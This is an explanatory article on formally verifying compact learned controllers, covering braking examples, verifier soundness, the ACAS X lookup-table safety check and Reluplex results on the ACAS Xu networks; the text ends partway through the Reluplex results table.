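# Formal verification of compact learned and evolved controllers

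## What it means to verify a controller

A controller is a rule that maps what a machine senses to what it does next. Examples include a thermostat and the software that tells a pilot to climb when another aircraft comes too close. To formally verify a controller is to prove mathematically that the machine will stay within stated limits under that rule, in every situation from a stated range. Engineers have long done this for rules they wrote themselves, but machine learning and simulated evolution now produce controllers that nobody wrote. Many of these are compact, meaning they need far less storage than a table that lists the same behaviour point by point. The value of a proof about such a controller depends on the exact statement proved and the model of the machine used in the proof.

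### Controllers and plants

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system under control, together with its equations of motion. For a car, the plant includes the mass, the brakes and the road. The controller and plant form a loop in which sensors measure the state, the controller selects an action, the plant moves, and the sensors measure again. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward, call the controller a policy.

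The rule can take several forms. A lookup table stores a score for every action at each point of a grid of states, and the machine takes the action that scores best at or around its current state. The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X stores its logic in such tables. They grow quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 values for each of six inputs, the grid has 64 million points. A neural network passes the inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, and the last layer outputs the action or a score for each action. The most common non-linear function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

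A decision tree sends the inputs through a chain of comparisons ("is the distance below 10 m?") until it reaches a leaf that specifies the action. A formula computes the action by arithmetic, for example a steering angle as a weighted sum of the car's offset from the lane centre and the rate at which that offset changes. A state machine is always in one of a few modes, and each new input determines the next mode and the action that goes with it, so the mode counts as part of the state. A graph controller consists of nodes joined by arrows. Each node does a small calculation on the values it receives, and the output nodes give the action.

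A controller of a given form, such as a decision tree, can be engineered, learned or evolved. A person designs an engineered controller from a stated principle, such as the physics of stopping distances. An algorithm produces a learned one by adjusting numbers to fit examples or to collect more reward. An evolved one comes from a program that repeatedly makes altered copies of candidate controllers, scores them and keeps the better ones. Only the engineered controller comes with a reason why it should work, and that reason often supplies much of a proof. The other two may not be harder to verify, though, because a verifier takes only the finished rule as input.

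### Input-output and closed-loop properties

An input-output property is a statement about a single run of the controller: every input from a given region yields an output in a given set. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

where f is the controller, X the set of inputs under consideration and Y the set of acceptable outputs. Such a statement is also called open-loop, because the plant does not occur in it. A closed-loop property is a statement about all trajectories of controller and plant together, for instance that no trajectory from an allowed starting state ever ends in a collision.

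Suppose a car's controller reads the distance d to a stationary obstacle, brakes fully whenever d is less than 10 m, and otherwise holds the current speed. The input-output property "if d is below 10 m, the output is *brake*" holds for every input and can be proved in one line. But if the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², it needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. The controller starts to brake at 10 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s (62 km/h), even though the controller satisfies the property throughout.

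The proof was correct, but it covered only the controller's output, and whether the car crashes also depends on its speed and brakes. Below 10 m/s, the same rule would be enough to prevent a crash because the car can stop in less than 10 m.

One can get a rule that works at any speed by starting from the collision and reasoning backwards. Suppose the controller takes a reading every T seconds and brakes whenever

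d < v²/10 + vT

The term vT is the distance the car covers before the next reading. Suppose also that the car starts with enough room to stop, so that d ≥ v²/10. If the controller does not brake, the car still has enough room to stop at the next reading. If it does brake, d and v²/10 both shrink at v metres per second, so the inequality holds until the car stops, at or before the obstacle. This is a closed-loop proof for any number of readings, and it doesn't require computing a trajectory. The function d − v²/10 is a simple certificate function, which is a function of the state whose sign and change over time establish safety. At 20 m/s and ten readings a second, the car starts to brake 42 m from the obstacle.

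We still have to check that the controller outputs *brake* whenever d < v²/10 + vT. This is again an input-output property, and a neural network could replace the hand-written rule as long as it satisfies the property. An input-output proof can therefore provide a closed-loop guarantee, provided that the property, unlike the arbitrary 10 m threshold, was derived from the plant.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, make this kind of reduction with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. In their introductory example, a car must keep its position p above zero, and the controller sets the velocity v directly, at least once every T seconds. The car stays safe for unlimited time if, wherever p > 0, the controller picks a v with p + Tv > 0. Most current tools for neural networks can check a condition this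 simple. Realistic driving leads to conditions with products of variables and a more complex logical structure. The usual tools do not accept these, so the same group built one that does.

In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the two kinds of verification step-wise and multi-step. Their example is a small robot that navigates by laser range measurements. The step-wise property is that the robot never chooses *forward* when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if the sensor readings are off by a bounded amount. The multi-step property is that no trajectory from the starting region ever enters a collision state. A policy can satisfy the step-wise property at every step and still violate the multi-step one, because small errors add up over a long run. Marzari and colleagues judge the step-wise tools more mature and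 found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. If a paper says that a neural controller was verified but doesn't specify the property, it is therefore probably an input-output property.

### Verifiers and their verdicts

A verifier takes a controller and a property and reports that the property holds, that it does not, or, with some methods, that the answer is unknown. Many verifiers search for a counterexample, a concrete input or trajectory that violates the property. A common tool for this is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution. The user writes the controller, the allowed inputs and the *negation* of the property as one formula. If the formula has no solution, no allowed input violates the property, so the property is proved. If it has a solution, that solution is a counterexample.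 "SAT" (satisfiable) is therefore the bad result. In the convention that *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) follows, it means that at least one input violates the property.

For the 10 m braking rule, one could ask the solver whether there is a state with speed v of at most 20 m/s in which the stopping distance, v²/10, exceeds the available distance d but the rule does not brake. The solver could return v = 20, d = 30, where the car needs 40 m to stop, has only 30 m, and keeps its speed. An engineer can act on that answer, which is a good part of the appeal of these tools.

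Other verifiers compute bounds. They pass the whole input region X through the controller at once and obtain a set that contains every possible output. If this set lies inside Y, the property holds. The set is usually larger than the true set of outputs, because finding the exact set takes a lot of computation. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x along two separate paths. The true output is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each path must allow for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot confirm that the output stays below 0.5. If the method splits the input range into quarters and treats each separately, the bounds shrink to ±0.25, which proves the property. Practical verifiers do this sort of splitting on a large scale, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

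A verifier is sound if its "safe" verdict is always true of the model it checked. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a real violation. The range method is sound because its set includes every possible output. Without splitting, it is incomplete, because it failed to prove a true statement. Soundness is essential to a safety argument because an unsound verifier may certify a machine that crashes, while an incomplete one only leaves some questions unanswered. Even a complete verifier may take longer than anyone can wait.

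Bounds can also be used to verify closed-loop properties. The reachable set of a closed loop contains every state it can enter from the allowed starting states. If a verifier computes this set, or a larger set containing it, and finds no collision states inside, it has proved that no collision can occur during the period covered. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) explains that one can also work backward from the collision states and compute every state that could lead to them. The machine is safe from any state outside this backward set, whereas the forward set only establishes safety for one chosen set of starting states. In both directions, overestimates in the bounds tend to accumulate. In the forward case, a slightly too wide range of controller outputs makes the next set of plant states too wide, and that set is the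 controller's next input. After enough steps, the computed set may include a collision state that no real trajectory comes near, which leaves the verifier unable to determine whether the loop is safe.

When the controller and plant have finitely many states, a simpler option is model checking, which explores all possible executions and either confirms the property or returns a sequence of states that violates it. A continuous plant must first be discretized, and Manganaris and colleagues consider it unrealistic in most cases to assume that the discrete model represents the environment faithfully.

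### Proof and simulation

Simulation is the obvious alternative to proof, and most machines get far more of it, but it only bounds how often a controller fails in the mix of situations the tester samples. If a controller completes n independent simulated runs without a failure, its failure rate per run for that mix is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A million clean runs therefore put the rate below about three in a million. If the tester samples speeds only up to 9 m/s, the 10 m braking rule passes all million runs, and the state with v = 20 and d = 30 never comes up. More runs over the same speeds would not help. A tester also cannot try every input, since the inputs are continuous and, as Liu and colleagues point out, effectively infinite in number.

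Targeted search is better than random runs at finding failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers methods that treat the system as a closed box and search for disturbances that make it fail, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. The survey's reason for using them is that formal verification may be impossible for complex systems. If a search finds a crash, it disproves safety as conclusively as a verifier would, but failing to find one does not prove that the controller is safe. Formal verification that returns only "holds" or "violated" does not show how likely a violation is, and a counterexample may be a state that occurs once in a century.

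### The model behind the proof

Every proof concerns a model of the plant and sensors. The braking proof above assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only half as much, the car needs 80 m to stop instead of 40, so the theorem is still true but no longer applies. The proof also assumed that the distance reading was exact, so it does not apply if the sensor has any error.

Proving a model safe does not by itself show that a real system is safe. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of a bouncing ball model that has been proved safe. Renaming its file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx does not make any car safer. The model is also inaccurate for real balls, because its proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, identifies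 two questions that a proof leaves open: whether the model represents real driving, and whether the software meets the model's conditions.

A runtime monitor does part of the checking while the machine is running. It is a small program that compares each measurement and control decision with what the verified model allows, and switches to a safe fallback when one falls outside those limits. Platzer describes a method that derives such monitors from the safety proof. The monitor for the ball model would correctly raise an alarm if it were applied to a real ball. The method needs a fallback that is still safe at the moment of the alarm, and not every machine has one.

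Simulation has the same weakness, because a simulator is a model too. Prebet and colleagues found that the driving simulator in their case study did not match its written specification. They then checked two networks trained in that simulator against conditions derived from the specification and found many counterexamples.

A proof about a controller may also fail to apply to the code that runs on the processor, because most neural network verifiers reason about real numbers, whereas the deployed code rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use between layers and that computes x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, its output never falls as x rises, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it can. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input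 of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994. The drop is tiny, but a proof that relies on the output never falling does not apply to the code. One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct verdicts they knew in advance. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11%, a wrong one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest.

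## The ACAS X lookup table and what was proved about it

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots of possible collisions and tells them how fast to climb or descend. It bases its decisions on a lookup table of scores that a computer calculated, so the entries do not come with written reasons. The table therefore raises much the same problem as a learned controller, except that a verifier can look up every entry.

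The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, credit TCAS with a substantial reduction in collision risk but describe its logic as difficult to modify and poorly suited to new surveillance inputs. ACAS X is the intended replacement. It is a family of systems that includes Xa for commercial planes and Xu for large unmanned aircraft, according to *ACAS X*, an overview by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC. The table and proofs discussed here belong to the system for large piloted aircraft, which gives only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu gives horizontal turns and has different tables, so these proofs do not apply to it.

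The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is the intruder. ACAS X is designed to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which the intruder enters a puck-shaped zone around the ownship, within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. For a single intruder, the system has 16 possible advisories, each of which restricts the ownship's vertical speed to a range. For example, Do Not Climb allows any rate up to zero, and Climb 1500 requires a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min. A further output, Clear of Conflict, means that the pilot doesn't need to do anything.

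### How a computer filled in the table

The design goes back to *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011), which models an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, time advances in steps, and at each step the system selects an action. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and each step can bring a reward or a penalty. The randomness accounts for noisy sensors and the variability of pilots, which *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists among the main difficulties of building such a system. The model gives an NMAC a large penalty. It also gives an advisory a small one, because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

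The score Q of action a in state s is the total reward to expect if the system takes a now and the best available action at every later step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward (negative for a penalty), and P is the probability that the next state is s′. The sum is over all possible next states, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. Dynamic programming solves this equation for all states, in effect by working backwards from the end of the encounter, where the outcome is known.

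As an invented example, suppose the optimiser assigns a penalty of 1 to an NMAC and 0.01 to an advisory. If the probability of an NMAC is 3% with silence and 0.5% with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 0.03 for silence and 0.015 for the advisory, so the system issues the advisory. If the probabilities are 0.8% and 0.1%, the expected penalties are 0.008 and 0.011, so the system stays silent, although an advisory would have reduced the risk. The table is optimal for the chosen penalties, but that does not make it free of collisions. It is also optimal only for the assumed pilot behaviour. Early versions of the logic assumed that pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way, and Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can degrade when real pilots deviate from this.

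The designers laid out the table's grid by picking a set of cut-points, or sampled values, for each input. Version 13 of the tables, the one that researchers later checked, had seven inputs:

| Input | Cut-points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Vertical speed of the ownship | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical speed of the intruder | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
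| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot was complying | 33 | |
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Angle between the relative velocity and the line joining the aircraft | 37 | 0 to 180° |

Multiplied together, these give about 648 billion combinations. The designers spaced the cut-points more closely where they expected precision to matter, for example every 50 ft at small altitude differences.

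In flight, the state almost always falls between cut-points, so ACAS X interpolates. For each advisory, it takes a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding grid points, with more weight on the nearer ones. It issues the advisory with the highest average, subject to additional heuristics.

### Deriving a safe region

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou analysed the MDP itself using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely various undesirable events are. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, object that this approach inherits the MDP's assumptions, including its division of continuous flight into discrete steps, and that every new version of the table requires a new analysis.

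Jeannin and colleagues instead started from the physics of flight. Tools for hybrid systems, which combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, could not handle the table directly because interpolation divides its state space into 29,212,664 regions. So they first worked out, for each advisory, the states from which obeying it rules out an NMAC. They proved these safe regions correct, then checked what the table advises there. The safe regions do not depend on the table or the MDP behind it, so a mistake in the MDP can show up as a disagreement between the safe regions and the table. They also use symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as the pilot's acceleration, so they can be reused for later versions of ACAS X.

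Their model assumes that the intruder keeps a constant velocity and that the relative horizontal velocity of the two aircraft does not change. The ownship's pilot controls its vertical acceleration. After an advisory such as Climb 1500, the pilot has up to 5 seconds to react and must then accelerate towards the required rate with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

To find the region for Climb 1500, suppose for the moment that the pilot reacts at once. The slowest response that still complies is to accelerate at the minimum value a from the current vertical speed v until she reaches the required speed w, and then to hold w. Her height gain after t seconds is

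h(t) = vt + at²/2 while she accelerates, and

h(t) = wt − (w − v)²/(2a) afterwards.

Every other compliant flight path lies on or above this one. The intruder is therefore in the safe region if, at every moment, it is either more than 500 ft away horizontally or more than 100 ft below this slowest path. Being above the path does not by itself make the intruder safe, because the pilot may climb as steeply as she likes.

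For example, an ownship may be in level flight with an intruder ahead at the same altitude. Climb 1500 requires a vertical speed of 25 ft/s. Accelerating to that speed at a quarter of g, or about 8 ft/s², the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft. If the aircraft approach each other at 800 ft/s, Climb 1500 is safe when the intruder is at least about 4,950 ft away.

With the pilot's delay added, the model allows her any acceleration within a stated limit before she reacts, and the worst she can do is push the aircraft down. If the limit is half of g and the delay is 5 seconds, she is descending at 80 ft/s when she starts to comply. The ownship then needs about 45 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder, and the safe distance grows considerably, to about 36,000 ft. A proof for the worst case has to cover this behavior, even though few real pilots would fly that way.

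To extend the head-on case to other angles, Jeannin and colleagues use the fact that the intruder moves in a straight horizontal line relative to the ownship. If this line misses the ownship by n feet, the intruder crosses the puck along a chord, so they only need to replace the radius of 500 ft with √(500² − n²). If n exceeds 500, no NMAC is possible.

### The proof in differential dynamic logic

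A geometric argument of this kind can easily contain a slip, especially once it has to cover climbs, descents, delays and changes of advisory. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote the encounter as a formula in differential dynamic logic, a language for statements about hybrid systems, and proved it with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. Their formulas have the form

p → [α] q

This means that if p holds at the start, q holds after every possible run of the program α. Here, p means that the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory, and q means that there is no NMAC. The program α is a loop. In each round, the system either keeps its advisory or switches to any other whose safe region contains the current state. The pilot picks any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft then move according to their differential equations for any length of time. Because the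 loop can repeat any number of times, the theorem is a closed-loop property that covers sequences of advisories over unlimited time.

The proof uses the safe region as an invariant, a condition that remains true in every round. As long as the pilot complies, the state never leaves the region, and no state in the region is an NMAC. The braking proof for the car worked the same way, but used the stopping distance instead of the slowest climb.

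The researchers needed two versions of each region. The definition above refers to "every moment", which suits a proof but would be slow to evaluate billions of times. To compare the regions with the table, they worked out an explicit version made of plain inequalities and proved the two equivalent. They had first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit version, which was significantly harder. Software could in theory have derived one version from the other, but with 18 variables, current algorithms would not finish in a reasonable time.

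### Safe and safeable advisories

An advisory is safe in this sense only if the pilot could follow it forever without an NMAC. When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the ACAS X developers, the developers told them this was too strict. ACAS X is designed to issue no advisory, or a mild one such as Do Not Climb, while there is still plenty of time, and a stronger one a few seconds later if the danger persists. The developers regarded most of the states that failed the test as false alarms.

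The researchers then introduced a weaker condition. An advisory is *safeable* if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. Proving this requires knowing where the ownship could be when the next advisory takes effect, which the slowest compliant path alone cannot establish. The model therefore also needs upper limits on the ownship's upward acceleration and climb rate, typically half of g and 10,000 ft/min. The slowest and fastest paths then enclose every position the ownship can reach by that time.

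Suppose the first advisory was to climb. The best remedy from the lowest of these positions is the strongest climb, and the best remedy from the highest is the strongest descent. The first advisory is safeable if at least one of these remedies works and no NMAC occurs in the meantime. Outside the safeable region, the proof does not guarantee that a later advisory can correct the first.

### The check of version 13

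Jeannin and colleagues used the explicit inequalities to test the table's advisories at the cut-points. The run over the 648 billion combinations took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. They repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of assumed pilot delay and acceleration.

A state counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory violated the condition *and* some other advisory satisfied it. States in which no advisory satisfied the condition were classed as "unresolvable", since no other choice was provably better.

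For the strict condition, they examined only states in which the previous output was Clear of Conflict. They reported about 196 billion such states, which is hard to reconcile with the grid, where each value of the previous advisory accounts for only about 20 billion. Between 14.79 and 15.45 billion were counterexamples, depending on the assumptions. The safeable condition produced far fewer, between 32 and 899 million. The following table gives the counts in millions. Its columns show when the pilot starts to follow the first and second advisories, and its rows show the acceleration the pilot may use before complying.

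| Acceleration before complying | 0 s and 1 s | 1 s and 2 s | 3 s and 5 s | 5 s and 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

The number of counterexamples, in the top row, falls as the pilot gets slower because more states then have no provably safe way out and are counted as unresolvable instead. The drop does not mean that the lookup table is safer. Unresolvable states rise from about 11.0 billion with an immediate response to 14.2 billion with the longest delay and the highest acceleration.

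Not all of these states are dangerous. The strict condition fails wherever ACAS X is merely waiting, and the researchers ran many of the strict counterexamples as test encounters on the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories. The safeable condition can also fail in a state from which escape is possible. It requires one follow-up advisory that works for every position the ownship might reach, whereas the real system selects the follow-up later, based on how the pilot responded. Jeannin and colleagues proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary. The counts are also not probabilities, because the grid gives a bizarre encounter the same weight as a common one.

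Some counterexamples did reveal faults. In one, the ownship climbs at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder that is 4,000 ft ahead, 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft/min. The horizontal gap closes at 200 ft/s, so the aircraft pass after 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude while they are still about 1,900 ft apart, and is about 560 ft above the intruder when they pass. The table's advisory was Do Not Climb. If the pilot obeys immediately, the ownship levels off about 70 ft above its starting altitude. The intruder descends 500 ft before they pass, which puts it only about 30 ft above the ownship. Unless a later advisory intervenes, ACAS X has caused an NMAC that would not have happened without it.

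In this case, the proof-based check confirmed a fault that the ACAS X team had independently found by simulation and was already working to correct.

A safeable counterexample is more worrying because a later advisory may not be able to correct it. In one example with a pilot delay of 5 seconds, an intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above the ownship. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder at 3,000 ft/min. The table advises the pilot to maintain her descent. But the strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps closing from above, and by the time a second advisory takes effect it is too late to climb. If the first advisory had been either Do Not Descend or Climb 1500, the pilot could still have avoided the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues passed encounters of this kind to the developers for robustness testing.

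### Between the cut-points

Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test of the tables rather than a verification. They checked the stored states but gave no guarantee for the interpolated states between them, where aircraft nearly always are.

Interpolation can produce an advisory that no neighbouring grid point would. Suppose three advisories score 10, 0 and 8 at one grid point and 0, 10 and 8 at the next. Halfway between, the averages are 5, 5 and 8, so the system issues the third advisory, although it scores highest at neither point. If the same advisory scores highest at all the surrounding grid points, it also scores highest everywhere between them, but the edge of its safe region may still lie between those points. A finer grid would make the gaps smaller but wouldn't eliminate them. A proof would have to treat each cell of the grid as a continuous region, which Jeannin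 and colleagues planned as a next step.

The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and it covered only the tables, without the heuristics that ACAS X applies on top of them.

A "verified table" can therefore mean that the scores are optimal for the MDP, that every stored state satisfies a proved safety condition, that every interpolated state does too, or that the complete system is safe with real sensors and pilots. Dynamic programming makes the scores optimal for the MDP. Version 13 failed the safety condition at millions of stored states, and nobody had yet tried to prove the claims about interpolated states or the complete system. The theorems are about the safe regions and apply to the table only at the cut-points where its advisory passed.

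### Intruders that manoeuvre

The assumption that the intruder flies straight ahead is a serious restriction, since its pilot is probably trying to avoid the collision too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

*Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) models the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. It uses differential game logic, an extension of differential dynamic logic that can express that a player has a winning strategy, meaning a way to reach a goal whatever the other player does. The ownship wins if no NMAC ever occurs, so a winning strategy for it works whether the intruder is hostile or merely confused.

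If the intruder can accelerate vertically by at most c, the ownship must accelerate by c more than the old minimum. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then still at least the old minimum, so the old safe region remains valid. This works only if the ownship can accelerate harder than the intruder. For example, an ownship with a required minimum of a quarter of g and a limit of half of g can compensate for an intruder that accelerates by up to a quarter of g. If the intruder can instead vary the horizontal closing speed, the region must be safe for every speed from zero to a stated maximum. The proof excludes an intruder that turns round to chase the ownship.

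Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a version for safeable advisories with a vertically manoeuvring intruder. Its safeable region requires that a safe follow-up advisory exist when the first one ends, a point that Jeannin and colleagues had not formally proved. The added realism made the proofs much longer. KeYmaera X checked the simplest one, for a single advisory and a straight-flying intruder, in 18 seconds, but took about 23 minutes to check the safeable version with a manoeuvring intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues left the combination of horizontal manoeuvres and safeable advisories to future work.

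These theorems give a weaker guarantee about the pilot's response than the earlier ones do. Jeannin and colleagues showed that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids an NMAC, whereas Cleaveland and colleagues showed only that at least one compliant response does. The pilot has to find that response without knowing the intruder's acceleration. Cleaveland and colleagues also did not compare the table with their new results, so it is unknown how many of its entries would pass against a manoeuvring intruder.

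## The ACAS Xu networks and their input-output properties

ACAS Xu, the member of the ACAS X family for large unmanned aircraft, avoids collisions by turning left or right. Its lookup table needs more than 2 GB of memory, which is a problem for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a few megabytes. The networks have no entries to check one by one, but because they are continuous functions, a proof can cover a whole region of inputs, including the states between cut-points that the check of the ACAS X table did not cover.

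### From a table to 45 networks

The table has seven inputs. Five describe the horizontal encounter: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two are the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The system can output Clear of Conflict, a weak turn to either side (1.5° per second) or a strong one (3° per second).

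*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the developers first compressed the table into a single network, then replaced it with 45 networks to make lookups faster. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation, from 0 to 100 seconds. Each network takes the remaining five inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes each, and outputs a score for each of the five advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

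Each network has 13,305 parameters: 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases in the first hidden layer, 50 × 50 weights and 50 biases in each of the next five, and 50 × 5 weights and 5 biases in the output layer. All the networks together have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each and 4.8 MB at eight. This difference probably explains why published sizes range from 2.4 to 5 MB.

A network this small cannot reproduce every score exactly, and some errors matter more than others. Suppose the table gives Clear of Conflict a score of 10.0 and a weak left turn 10.2, and the lowest score determines the advisory. A network that outputs 9.8 and 10.4 is off by 0.2 on both but still picks Clear of Conflict. A network that outputs 10.2 and 10.0 is off by the same amounts but picks the turn. The squared error, which is the usual training loss, is the same for both networks.

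The developers used an asymmetric loss instead. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, explain that it encourages the network to approximate both the scores and the choice of the best advisory. The loss penalizes harmful errors more heavily, which here are overestimating the cost of the best advisory and underestimating the cost of another. If it multiplies harmful errors by ten, the second network in the example has ten times the loss of the first.

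This makes wrong advisories rarer but does not rule them out, because training uses only a finite set of states. Earlier certification work had tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for a network, since a fault could lie between the tested inputs.

### Ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten input-output properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. The network must not output Clear of Conflict:

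1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 ⇒ Clear of Conflict does not have the lowest score

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder in radians (0.06 is about 3.4°), and ψ is its heading relative to the ownship's, where π is exactly opposite. The speeds v_own and v_int are in feet per second. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are for a previous output of Clear of Conflict and at least 60 seconds of remaining vertical separation, where it can be reasonable to do nothing yet.

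Property 1 covers a distant and much slower intruder (ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145, v_int ≤ 60) and requires the Clear of Conflict score to be at most 1,500. Property 8 applies only to the network for a previous weak left turn and 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation. It covers an intruder that is at most 60,760 ft away, behind the ownship on the right (−π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π), and flying in nearly the same direction (−0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1), with both speeds between 600 and 1,200. The network must either continue the weak left turn or output Clear of Conflict.

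### How Reluplex decides a property

Reluplex is an SMT solver that Katz and colleagues built for ReLU networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex assigns a value to every variable and repairs one violated limit at a time. It stops when all limits hold or when no permitted change to the other variables can bring a variable back within its limits. The second case proves that the system has no solution.

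A neural network would be a linear system if it had no ReLUs. A ReLU is linear only once it is known to be active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Trying every combination of states for all 300 ReLUs would produce 2³⁰⁰ linear systems. Reluplex avoids most of this work by giving each ReLU separate input and output variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. It repairs these violations like any others, and splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only if the repairs keep failing.

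The following network has two ReLUs:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), with x between −1 and 3

Its output is 0 for negative x, rises with x up to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. To prove that y stays below 1.2, the user asks Reluplex to find an input with y ≥ 1.2. Reluplex might start by setting y to 1.2. The first ReLU must then output 1.2, so x must be 1.2. But the second ReLU then receives 0.2 and has to output 0.2, which lowers y to 1. Raising x to 1.4 also gives y = 1.

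After a few such repairs, Reluplex splits on the second ReLU. In the inactive case, x is at most 1, so the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and y cannot reach 1.2. In the active case, x is at least 1, so the first ReLU is also active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds.

Only one of the two ReLUs needed a split, because the resulting limits on x determined enough about the other. Similarly, in the much larger ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues allowed five repairs per ReLU before splitting it, and often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to settle the rest.

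General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues gave four SMT solvers and the optimiser Gurobi eight simple queries on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Two of the SMT solvers answered none, the other two answered two each, and Gurobi answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, in 93 seconds or less.

### What Reluplex found in 2017

The times below are totals over the networks in each row.

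| Property | Requirement | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: Clear of Conflict scores at most 1,500 | Holds for 41 networks, 4 time-outs | 110 h, without the time-outs |
| 2 | Same states: Clear of Conflict is not the worst advisory | Holds for 1 network | 8 min |
| | | Violated by 35 networks | 23 h |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no Clear of Conflict | Holds for 42 networks | 7.8 h |
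| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: no Clear of Conflict | Holds for 42 networks | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | Holds for 1 network | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away: Clear of Conflict | Holds for 1 network | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | Time-out on 1 network | |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or Clear of Conflict | Violated by 1 network | 11 h |
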